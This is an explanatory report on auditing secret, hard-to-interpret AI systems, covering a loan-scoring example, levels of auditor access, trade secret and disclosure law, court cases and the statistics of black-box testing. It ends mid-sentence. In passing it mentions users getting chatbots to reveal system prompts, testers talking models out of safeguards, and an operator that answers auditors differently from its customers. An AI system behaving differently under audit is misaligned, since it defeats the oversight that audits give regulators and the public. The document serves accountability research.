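# Auditing AI systems that companies keep secret and nobody fully understands

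## What an audit of an AI system is, and what stands in its way

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check of the system, or of the company running it, against a stated claim, rule or standard. Regulators, customers, researchers and journalists want audits because AI now helps decide who gets a loan or a job interview, and because the companies developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) make safety claims that outsiders cannot easily test. Outside audits are difficult because the company often does not have to share its data, model or records, and the system's workings are hard to interpret even for someone with full access.

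### One refused loan

Suppose a person applies to an American bank for a car loan. The bank has bought a scoring model from a vendor. It sends the applicant's details to the vendor's software, gets back a score, and refuses anyone below a cut-off the bank has chosen. This applicant scores below it.

Lenders already use models far more complicated than the old scorecards. The US lender Affirm has started underwriting purchases with a model built on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can't See* (2026). The new model approves some people whom the company's earlier models would have declined.

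An applicant who is refused a loan gets a letter that must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal under Regulation B, which implements the federal law against discrimination in lending. The bank cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. It can give "age of automobile" as a reason if the model really scored that factor, and it does not have to explain how or why an old car counted against the applicant. If the score came from a consumer reporting agency, the bank must also name the agency and disclose the key factors that lowered the score, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained in *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*. From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must also show applicants all the data that an AI used to deny them a loan, as Crosman reported in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026).

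The applicant can't learn from any of this how the model treated anybody else. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, point out that rivals can buy a factory's product and take it apart, while a decision system makes separate decisions about many different people. Often only the company making those decisions can look at them together.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated CK's credit too low. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in February 2025 that CK was entitled to a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied" (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). Neither the algorithm itself nor a list of every computational step would satisfy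 that requirement.

The bank sees more than the applicant. It has the data it sent, the scores that came back and, for the people it approved, a record of who repaid. How much it sees of the model itself depends on its contract with the vendor. The bank must report the model's reasons accurately even though it may be unable to inspect the model. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, takes the position that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defense. Some lenders use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. The bureau warned that these explanations only approximate the model and that the lender must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

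In April 2026, the three US federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance covers the validation of vendor products, but according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative AI. The consultancy iason interprets it as holding banks accountable for vendor models even though banks have only a limited view of the proprietary parts.

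The vendor has the training data, the code, the model and its own test results. After it sells the model to a bank, it may know little about where the bank sets its cut-off, when staff override the score, or which borrowers default.

A regulator can compare thousands of the bank's decisions, while an applicant has only their own to examine. But an examiner who works from the bank's files learns only as much about the vendor's model as the vendor told the bank. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI. The framework is titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), the agency's new term for AI. It covers credit decisions and creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Better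 Markets, a nonprofit that lobbies for stricter financial oversight, objects that the framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. It also wants independent audits of lending models, as reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

### Secrecy and opacity

People who call the vendor's model a "black box" may mean that it is secret, because the owner will not show it, or that it is opaque, because nobody can readily interpret it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that the researcher Cynthia Rudin distinguished in 2019 between models too complex for anyone to understand and models closed to people without proprietary access. Jenna Burrell had earlier listed technical illiteracy as a further source of opacity, since code that an engineer reads easily may mean nothing to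 a judge. Hiring an expert solves that problem, but not opacity in the strict sense, often called the black box problem, which is the difficulty of saying why a learned model gave an output even with access to its full code and parameters.

The loan example shows why the distinction between secrecy and opacity matters. If the vendor publishes the model, the bank's engineers can rerun the applicant's file and reproduce the score exactly, but they may still be unable to say in plain words what about the applicant produced it. If the vendor instead replaces the model with a secret scorecard of ten rules that any loan officer could follow, the system is no longer opaque, but the applicant knows no more than before.

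Secrecy and complexity also call for different remedies. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) classes institutional secrecy and poor documentation as "accidental" opacity, which organizations can and should reduce. It argues that nobody can eliminate the opacity intrinsic to complex models, so it needs to be managed. That may concede too much, because a company chooses what sort of model to use and so is partly responsible for how opaque it is. For this reason, Cofone and Strandburg advise against taking claims of technical inscrutability at face value.

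They are equally wary of the reasons companies give for secrecy. One is trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to guard. Another is that applicants who knew the rules would game them by tailoring their applications. Cofone and Strandburg answer that gaming requires a factor that applicants can change easily and without becoming more creditworthy. Nobody can game the choice of training data or the objective the designers set, so a vendor could disclose both without that risk.

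### Why the source code is not enough

A simple scoring model might compute a sum for each applicant,

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

where the x's are facts (income, existing debt, age of the car), and then convert it into an estimated chance of default, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The numbers b, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the model's parameters. No programmer chooses their values. A training program starts from arbitrary ones, computes a chance of default for each loan in a file of past loans, compares it with what the borrower actually did, and nudges every parameter in the direction that makes the error smaller. It repeats this until the error stops falling. From then on the parameters stay fixed, and each new applicant's facts go through the same arithmetic. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) gives the usual names for the two steps, training and inference.

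With three weights, an auditor can read the model directly. If w₃ is positive, an older car raises the estimated risk. A neural network chains together many such sums, with thousands to billions of parameters, and no single number in it stands for the car. Each step is still plain arithmetic, but together the steps don't form anything a person would recognize as a reason. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this difficulty prediction opacity and distinguishes it from learning opacity, the difficulty of understanding how the network learned what it did.

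The vendor's source code gives an auditor the formula, the list of inputs and the error that training tries to reduce. But it might not include the parameter values, and it does not include the loan records used to set them. The same code trained on another bank's customers produces a different model, which may refuse different people.

Auditors ask for the training data because a model can pick up its gaps and biases. A file of past loans, for example, records repayment only for people who got loans, so a model trained on it has little information about the kind of applicant earlier lenders turned away. Amazon once built a tool to screen job applicants' CVs and found in testing that it systematically disadvantaged women, a case that opens Cofone and Strandburg's article. The tool had reproduced the technology industry's existing bias. An auditor looking for the source of such a pattern would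 do better to start with the hiring records than with the code.

### What counts as an audit

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* found no settled meaning for "algorithmic audit", and some laws use "audit" for what amounts to a company's self-assessment. Two definitions from 2026 nearly contradict each other. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box*, the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa describes an AI audit as a way of learning how a system works without direct access to its internals, usually without the company's cooperation. Metaxa traces the method to 1960s studies that tested whether employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "frontier AI auditing" only for third-party work based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Defining an audit as a check against a stated claim, rule or standard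 covers both, whatever the level of access.

Audits also differ in who conducts them. An external audit is conducted by someone who neither works for the company nor is under its control. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses "external" more narrowly, for independent auditors the company hires, and calls regulators, journalists and others it does not hire "third-party". Both groups are external under the broader definition, but an auditor who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

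Transparency is the disclosure of information about a system to the public, a regulator or an auditor. A vendor can be transparent to the OCC and closed to everyone else. Auditability is the degree to which a system's design, records and available access let an auditor reach a reliable conclusion. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) stress in *Can AI be Auditable?* that a system can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable. An examiner could establish that the loan model refuses older applicants more often than their repayment record warrants, even if nobody understands the model's arithmetic. A system can also be transparent without being auditable, as when a vendor publishes a long description of its model that contains nothing an auditor could check.

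An audit trail is a set of linked logs (automatic, time-stamped records) and documents from which someone can reconstruct a past decision or event. For the loan, a good trail would include the application as submitted, any data the bank added, the version of the model, the score, the cut-off on that day, any intervention by staff and the letter. Verma and colleagues discuss a closely related property called "reviewability", and some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require logs for certain systems. Without a trail, a person appealing a decision has little evidence to use. The legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, whom Cofone and Strandburg quote, observed that the lack of audit trails made automated government decisions difficult to challenge.

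Audits also differ in what they examine. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) distinguishes the model, its application and its governance. An audit of the loan model would feed it test applicants and study the scores. An audit of the deployed system would cover the bank's cut-off, the people who actually apply and the staff who overrule the score. A model that passed on its own could fail this audit because the bank had set the cut-off badly. An audit of governance would examine how the vendor tests its models, who approves a release and what happens when a customer reports an error. Any of these audits can cover past decisions or, as Cen and Alur add, take place before release or consider cases that have not yet come up.

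### Four levels of access

Companies are obliged to give financial auditors their data, but AI auditors usually cannot count on receiving it. Cen and Alur list several factors that affect what AI auditors get: the company's wish to protect proprietary technology, the security and privacy risks of opening up models and personal data, and the auditor's limited money and expertise.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes three levels of access from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" access for everything that surrounds the model. In the table, an auditor with black-box access to the loan system sees the bank's yes or no but not the score.

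| Access | What the auditor receives | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Permission to send inputs and see outputs | Does the answer change if only the age of the car changes? | What chance of default did the model give an applicant it refused? |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal signals, such as output probabilities | How close did this applicant come to approval? | Which internal steps make use of the age of the car? |
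| White-box | The model's parameters and internal activations (the values it computes along the way), often with permission to retrain it | Does the model internally compute a stand-in for the applicant's ethnicity? | Which past loans did the vendor leave out of the training data? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, logs, internal test results, interviews with staff | Did the vendor's own tests show worse results for young applicants? | What would the model decide about an applicant who appears in no record? |

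The rows do not form a strict order, since an auditor might have all of the vendor's documents but no way to query the model. Grey-box access covers a wide range, and Casper and colleagues place "de facto white-box" access at its most permissive end. This access lets an auditor run any analysis on the model indirectly but not copy its parameters.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. Diakopoulos gives the example of testing whether further training would remove a chatbot's safeguards, where having the model's parameters helps. Researchers disagree about how much access audits need in general. Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit, while Casper and colleagues argue that it is not enough for a rigorous one.

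### Questions and evidence

This raises three questions. Why does a company's control over its system hinder an external audit? What access have governments and independent auditors had or been offered? How far can an audit trail explain a decision like the refused loan?

The evidence on the obstacles to auditing is varied. Statutes, contracts and court rulings determine what a company may withhold, though companies do not always comply. Mathematical proofs establish limits on what any auditor can learn by questioning a model, but they rely on assumptions that a given model may not meet. In controlled experiments, researchers vary the auditor's access and compare the results, usually on models prepared for the purpose. Audits of deployed systems and surveys of company disclosures cover real products, but only the parts outsiders could reach. Evaluators who have worked inside AI companies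 have published case reports, often under terms the company agreed to. Engineers have tested ways to inspect a model without exposing it, and incident records show which logs existed after something went wrong.

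## What statutes, contracts and courts let companies keep secret

Unless a statute, contract or court order entitles an auditor to examine a company's model, the company can usually refuse without relying on any legal right to secrecy. Secrecy law matters when the company wants to stop someone who has such an entitlement or who tries to find out about the system without asking.

### The test for a trade secret

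Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires member countries to protect confidential business information that meets three conditions. The people who normally deal with such information must not generally know it or have easy access to it, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive copies this test almost word for word, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets it out in full. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act, also from 2016, requires much the same. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have actual or potential economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot easily discover it by proper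 means.

Companies don't register trade secrets, so no office checks their claims in advance. Hattingh (2025) points out in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that a claim is often tested only in court, and that until then a firm has an incentive to treat doubtful material as if it qualified. Hattingh's long list of what might qualify at an AI company includes the model's architecture, research ideas, business strategies and even knowledge of what does not work.

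The parameters, or weights, of a closed frontier model easily pass the test. The company guards them, and a rival that obtained them could run the model without paying to train it. A company that lets anyone download its weights gives up that protection.

Training data is a harder case because much of it comes from public web pages, which no company can claim as secrets. But the EU definition also covers information that is secret in the "configuration and assembly of its components". A company can therefore claim its selection of pages, the proportions it mixed them in and how it cleaned them.

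System prompts, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation with a chatbot, can also qualify as trade secrets, but their protection is less secure because a prompt that has circulated widely is no longer secret. Users often get chatbots to repeat their system prompts, and Anthropic and xAI have published some of theirs.

Secrecy claims over test results look weaker still. A clever testing method may be very valuable to a rival. But a finding that the loan model scores older applicants too harshly is worth keeping secret mainly because customers and regulators might act on it. This is probably not the kind of commercial value the legal test requires. The vendor could reply that a rival would save money by learning which designs had failed.

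A valid trade secret claim lets a company sue people who steal, leak or misuse the information, but both the US act and the EU directive allow a competitor to buy a product and work out how it functions. The directive also leaves in force any law that requires companies to give secrets to public authorities in the public interest. An inspector with a statutory power to read a vendor's records does not misappropriate trade secrets by reading them.

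### Control without ownership

No general property right covers facts, although companies often say that they own their data. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that copyright protects an original selection or arrangement of facts but not the facts themselves, so nobody owns the fact that a certain borrower missed two payments. The EU, unlike the US, also has a database right, which lasts 15 years and lets someone who has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database stop others from extracting a substantial part of them.

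The loan vendor controls access to its information. It keeps the loan file on its own servers, its employees sign confidentiality agreements, and its contracts can forbid banks from passing on what it tells them. A bank willing to show an auditor the vendor's documentation may therefore be barred by contract from doing so.

*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by the advocacy group CAIDP, objects that Elon Musk's company xAI treats personal data and copyrighted works obtained from others as its own proprietary information. xAI could answer that a collection can be secret even if every item in it came from someone else. That is an argument for keeping the collection as a whole secret, but it is a poor reason for refusing to tell a writer whether the collection includes a particular book, unless so many people ask that a rival could reconstruct the collection from the answers.

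### Rules against looking

An outsider with only black-box access is also bound by a contract, the product's terms of service. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use told users not to reverse engineer its models, extract output automatically or bypass its safety measures. An auditor who sends a chatbot ten thousand scripted questions, or tries to talk it out of its safeguards, could breach such terms. The company can then close the account without going to court. Such terms also narrow what trade secret law allows, because the EU directive lets people study and test a product only if they have no valid legal duty to refrain.

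American researchers used to fear prosecution as well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Researchers who wanted to create fictitious accounts on hiring websites, to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated, asked a federal court whether breaching the sites' terms of service would violate the act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates held that it would not, and therefore dismissed the case as moot.

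A year later the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States*, about a Georgia police sergeant who took money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Court held 6–3 that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. Using permitted access for a bad purpose doesn't count. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits or whether a technical barrier is required.

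A civil suit is now the more likely threat. X Corp., Musk's social media company, sued two nonprofits that had scraped posts from its platform to study hate speech. On appeal, one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. But even a weak suit is expensive to defend, and most research groups have less money than X.

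Governments have also used trade agreements to limit their own power to demand code. Article 19.16 of the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each country from demanding access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using another member's software. A Mexican law requiring every American vendor of scoring software to deposit its code before selling there would probably violate the article. A regulator or court can still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination if it protects the code from unauthorized disclosure. It is unclear whether a yearly audit of every vendor would count as specific, or whether the weights of a trained model count as an "algorithm". In 2023 the US government stopped supporting such clauses in negotiations at the World Trade Organization,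 partly to leave room for regulating technology companies.

Copyright gives developers another reason to keep their training data secret, because naming the books they used gives the books' authors evidence. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reported that two publishers and a group of authors have since filed three suits over xAI's chatbot Grok, alleging that the companies behind it used pirated books. American judges have disagreed about whether training on copyrighted works is lawful, so companies can't be sure what an admission would cost them. Thirteen authors who lost to Meta on that point cited the conflicting rulings when they asked to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

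Litigation may not produce a full list either. In another copyright suit, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used in training. The judge called the idea that there were only nine "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

### Secret scores in court

Courts have had to decide what happens when a secret score affects somebody's liberty, job or credit. The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a Northpointe program that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one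 to ten by comparing the defendant with a larger group. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The trial judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when ruling out probation.

Northpointe called COMPAS a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that this violated his due process right to be sentenced on accurate information, because he could not check the score. The court disagreed. It reasoned that he could verify the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history in the report, and that he and the judge had seen the same copy. It also found that the score had not been decisive, since the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence and said it would have been the same without the score.

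The court did impose conditions on using COMPAS scores. A score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can safely remain in the community. Any sentencing report containing one must warn the judge that Northpointe keeps the weights secret, that no study has validated the tool for Wisconsin, that research has questioned whether such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk, and that the tool must keep being re-checked as populations change. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that all seven justices agreed on the outcome and that the developer had not designed COMPAS for sentencing.

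The reasoning about accuracy is weak because, in the formula for the loan score, checking the answers would verify the x's but not the w's. A defense expert, David Thompson, testified that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Judges who read the warnings will learn that this information is missing, but they still won't have it.

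Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that estimates how much a teacher has raised pupils' test scores, and used low ratings as a ground for ending contracts. SAS kept its method secret, and the district did not check the ratings. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge rejected several of the teachers' claims but let their procedural due process claim go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to make sure their ratings were correct. Even the teachers' expert, who had seen far more of the code than any teacher could, had been unable to reproduce the ratings.

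The judge reasoned that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to strike down the policy and leave the trade secret alone, and so did not order SAS to reveal anything. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while the scores remained unverifiable. This remedy puts the burden of secrecy on the public body that chose the product, which can then demand better terms from its vendor. The remedy doesn't help someone whom a private bank has refused, because constitutional due process binds only the government.

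Some criminal courts have given the defense access to secret source code. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a defendant's experts could examine the source code of a DNA-analysis program under a protective order that forbids them to share what they learn. A federal court issued a similar order for the same program in the prosecution of Lafon Ellis.

Unlike Loomis, CK was covered by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information. The company claimed trade secrecy, but an Austrian federal court ruled against it in 2019. Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company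 had already done enough.

The information the company gave CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, but its actual profiling had classed her as unable to pay ten euros a month. An expert appointed by a Vienna court concluded that she needed at least the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her verify this, the expert said, the company should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

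The Court of Justice of the European Union wanted CK to get an explanation she could understand, so it did not give her the formula. But under the ruling, a company that thinks the requested information contains a trade secret must hand it to a court or supervisory authority, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains. That body then weighs the competing interests in the case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The GDPR rules out such a law, according to a court statement that Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reproduces.

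The European approach deals with the weakness in *Loomis*, because a court or authority sees the secret and can compare it with the company's explanation. The contradictory information CK received shows why that comparison matters. But the right belongs to individuals, so it does not entitle a research group to examine thousands of decisions for a pattern. It also depends on courts and authorities having people who can understand what a company hands over.

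### California's training-data law

Since January 1, 2026, California Civil Code section 3111, enacted as AB 2013, has required developers to post a summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, how it cleaned them, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. The law exempts systems solely for security, systems solely for operating aircraft, and defense systems available only to the federal government.

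*California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the law has no exemption for trade secrets and specifies no penalty. Another law firm, Ervin Cohen & Jessup, reports that legislators softened the bill during drafting by replacing a required description of each dataset with a "high-level summary", which reveals less to competitors.

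*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary of its training data lists broad sources, such as public material, partners' data, users and synthetic data. California's law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, so an illustrator may get a lead from the summary but not find out whether a particular drawing was used. An auditor who suspected that a model's fault came from its training data would get a rough idea of where to look but would still need the data.

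xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the deadline. Its complaint described training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, argued that the law took its property without compensation, compelled it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow. The day after suing, it posted a short summary that it said revealed no secrets.

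On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that, on xAI's property claim, the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had mostly described the AI industry in general. It never alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, and it conceded that many companies' datasets overlap. Federal courts can accept such details under seal, which would let a company describe a trade secret without making it public.

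On the free speech claim, the judge treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. The judge found that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but had not shown that it was likely to win (quoted in MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026). xAI's own complaint weakened its vagueness argument, because it used the word "dataset" throughout without apparent difficulty.

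xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. Popular AI found no decision as of November 28. The district court has paused its own proceedings, and the duty to publish remains in force. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which the state would need a compelling interest and a closely fitted law. California wants a more lenient test for factual information about products. One of the appeal judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end.

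A broad ruling for the company might reach beyond training data and endanger the safety disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Campaigners against the suit interviewed for the article think the company will probably lose. Even after such a ruling, a duty to show records to a regulator in confidence might survive. PPC Land reports that Judge Bernal distinguished laws that make a company address the public from laws that make it report to the government.

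The property argument could also grow stronger with time. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which Hattingh discusses, the Supreme Court considered pesticide data Monsanto submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency under a promise of secrecy. It held that disclosing the data would take Monsanto's property, but it did not block disclosure, because the company could seek compensation from the government. Disclosing data submitted later, when there was no such promise, would not be a taking. In 2002 an appeals court went further and protected Philip Morris's lists of cigarette ingredients without any explicit promise of secrecy, because the law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep them secret. Hattingh worries that legislators who exempt AI companies' trade secrets today will create the same expectation of secrecy and make it harder to require disclosure later.

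### Publication and confidential inspection

AB 2013 requires companies to tell the public about their data, while CK's case concerned what a company must show a court or regulator. Gauci's *Secrecy Without Oversight* criticizes the confidentiality rules in the EU's AI Act for not distinguishing publication from confidential disclosure to an authority. This distinction is useful for testing companies' reasons for secrecy, several of which are good.

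Rivals do copy one another, and xAI told the Ninth Circuit that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect. That is a fair argument against publishing a detailed list, but a much weaker one against giving access to an inspector who has promised confidentiality and works for no competitor. Companies have accepted such arrangements in litigation. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for authors who were suing it examine training data in a secured room, on a computer without internet access.

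But inspectors can change jobs, and they can't unlearn what they have seen. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal source code. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit for the second time, because asking new hires about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. The law may therefore give a company little protection when people leave with knowledge in their heads. That risk justifies rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before an inspector joins a rival, but it hardly justifies refusing inspection.

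The risk of weight theft is a stronger objection, because it applies to access by inspectors as well as by the public. Every extra copy of a model, and every extra person with access to it, increases that risk. Insiders may also steal secrets. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing confidential files about its AI computing systems. A company therefore has good reason not to send its weights to an auditor's office, but less reason to refuse "de facto white-box" access, since the weights can then stay on its own machines.

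Publishing users' personal data, such as loan files or private conversations, would be indefensible because it would expose the users rather than the company. The GDPR still lets data protection authorities obtain all the personal data they need for their work, and it binds their staff to professional secrecy even after they leave. A private auditor has no such power and would need a lawful basis for seeing the data, so a company may be right to offer a sample, or records with the names removed. But removing too much can defeat the audit. CK's expert wanted other people's scores because one person's file could not show whether the company had applied the same rule to everyone.

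Published details can also help people misuse a system. A report on how testers got a model to assist with a biological weapon might teach others to do the same. This is a reason to redact the published version and choose inspectors carefully. But somebody outside the company still has to judge whether the danger is under control, and they need the full report to do so.

Companies are less likely to mention fear of being sued as a reason for refusing audits. An auditor who finds pirated books or a discriminatory score will write it down, and a plaintiff may later obtain the report through a court. Keeping the report from the public does not remove that risk, so fear of lawsuits may explain some refusals that the other reasons can't. Legislators could reduce the risk by restricting the use of audit reports in lawsuits, but people harmed by the system would then lose some of their best evidence.

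## What can be proved about testing a system by questions alone

An auditor with only black-box access to the loan system can measure how it treats large groups of people by sending it applications and recording the answers. Rare failures are much harder to measure this way, and an operator that treats the auditor differently from its customers can make the results worthless.

### Measuring a gap between groups

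Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the system approves younger applicants more often than older ones. The usual measure is the demographic parity gap, which is the share of one group that gets a favorable decision minus the same share for the other group. If the system approves 62% of younger applicants and 55% of older ones, the gap is 7 percentage points. The measure uses only the decisions, so the auditor doesn't need to know who would have repaid. But it also ignores any differences in income or debt between the groups, so a gap doesn't prove unlawful discrimination.

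The auditor submits n randomly chosen applicants from each group. By chance, the measured gap will differ a little from the true one, with a standard deviation of

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₁ and p₀ are the two approval rates. This is largest when both rates are 50%, and then it equals √(1/(2n)). About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth, so a margin of 5 points requires 1.96 × √(1/(2n)) = 0.05. Solving for n gives about 770 queries per group.

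The number of queries needed is the same for a ten-rule scorecard and for a neural network with billions of parameters. Narrowing the margin of error to one point takes 25 times as many queries, or about 19,200 per group. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) explains how an auditor who knows what type of model the company uses can sometimes use far fewer queries by choosing each one based on earlier answers.

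Whether 5 points is precise enough depends on the approval rates. Under a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, every group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. Rates of 80% and 75% pass easily, but 20% and 15% fail.

### Failures too rare to show up

Some audits look for things that should almost never happen, such as a chatbot helping someone make a weapon. If a system fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that n random queries produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n queries without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from a new kind of operation.

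After 10,000 queries without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. In a system that answers a billion requests a day, that would be 300,000 failures daily. The true number could also be zero, and the test can't show which is right. A billion requests is realistic, since people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a billion would take three billion queries without a failure, and a person or program would have to check every answer.

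*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate rare failure rates from fewer queries. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad behavior and extrapolates from the riskiest ones. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

More accurate methods tend to need more access. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) use the change that safety training made to a model's token probabilities (the chances it gives to each possible next piece of text) to make failures more common. They then measure the higher rate and extrapolate back to the original one. By checking about 1,000 outputs, they could estimate failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, which can take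 hundreds of thousands of outputs to measure directly. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal representations to devote more of the testing to partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure. Both methods need access that an auditor who sees only finished answers doesn't have.

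### Test queries that differ from real use

The calculations for gaps and for rare failures both assume that the auditor's queries resemble real use and that the operator answers the auditor as it answers everyone else.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that developers test on data containing very little snow, but whose owner drives only in a snowy region. To put numbers on this mismatch, suppose that a certain type of request always makes an unsafe model fail, and that it accounts for one in 100,000 test queries but one in five real requests. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 random test queries will include no request of this type. In that case, the auditor would apply the 3/n rule and put the failure rate below 0.03%, when the rate in real use is 20%.

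No cleverer analysis of the same answers can fix this, because the unsafe model and a perfectly safe one usually give identical results in the test. Srivastava proves that any estimate of the real failure rate will be off, on average, by at least

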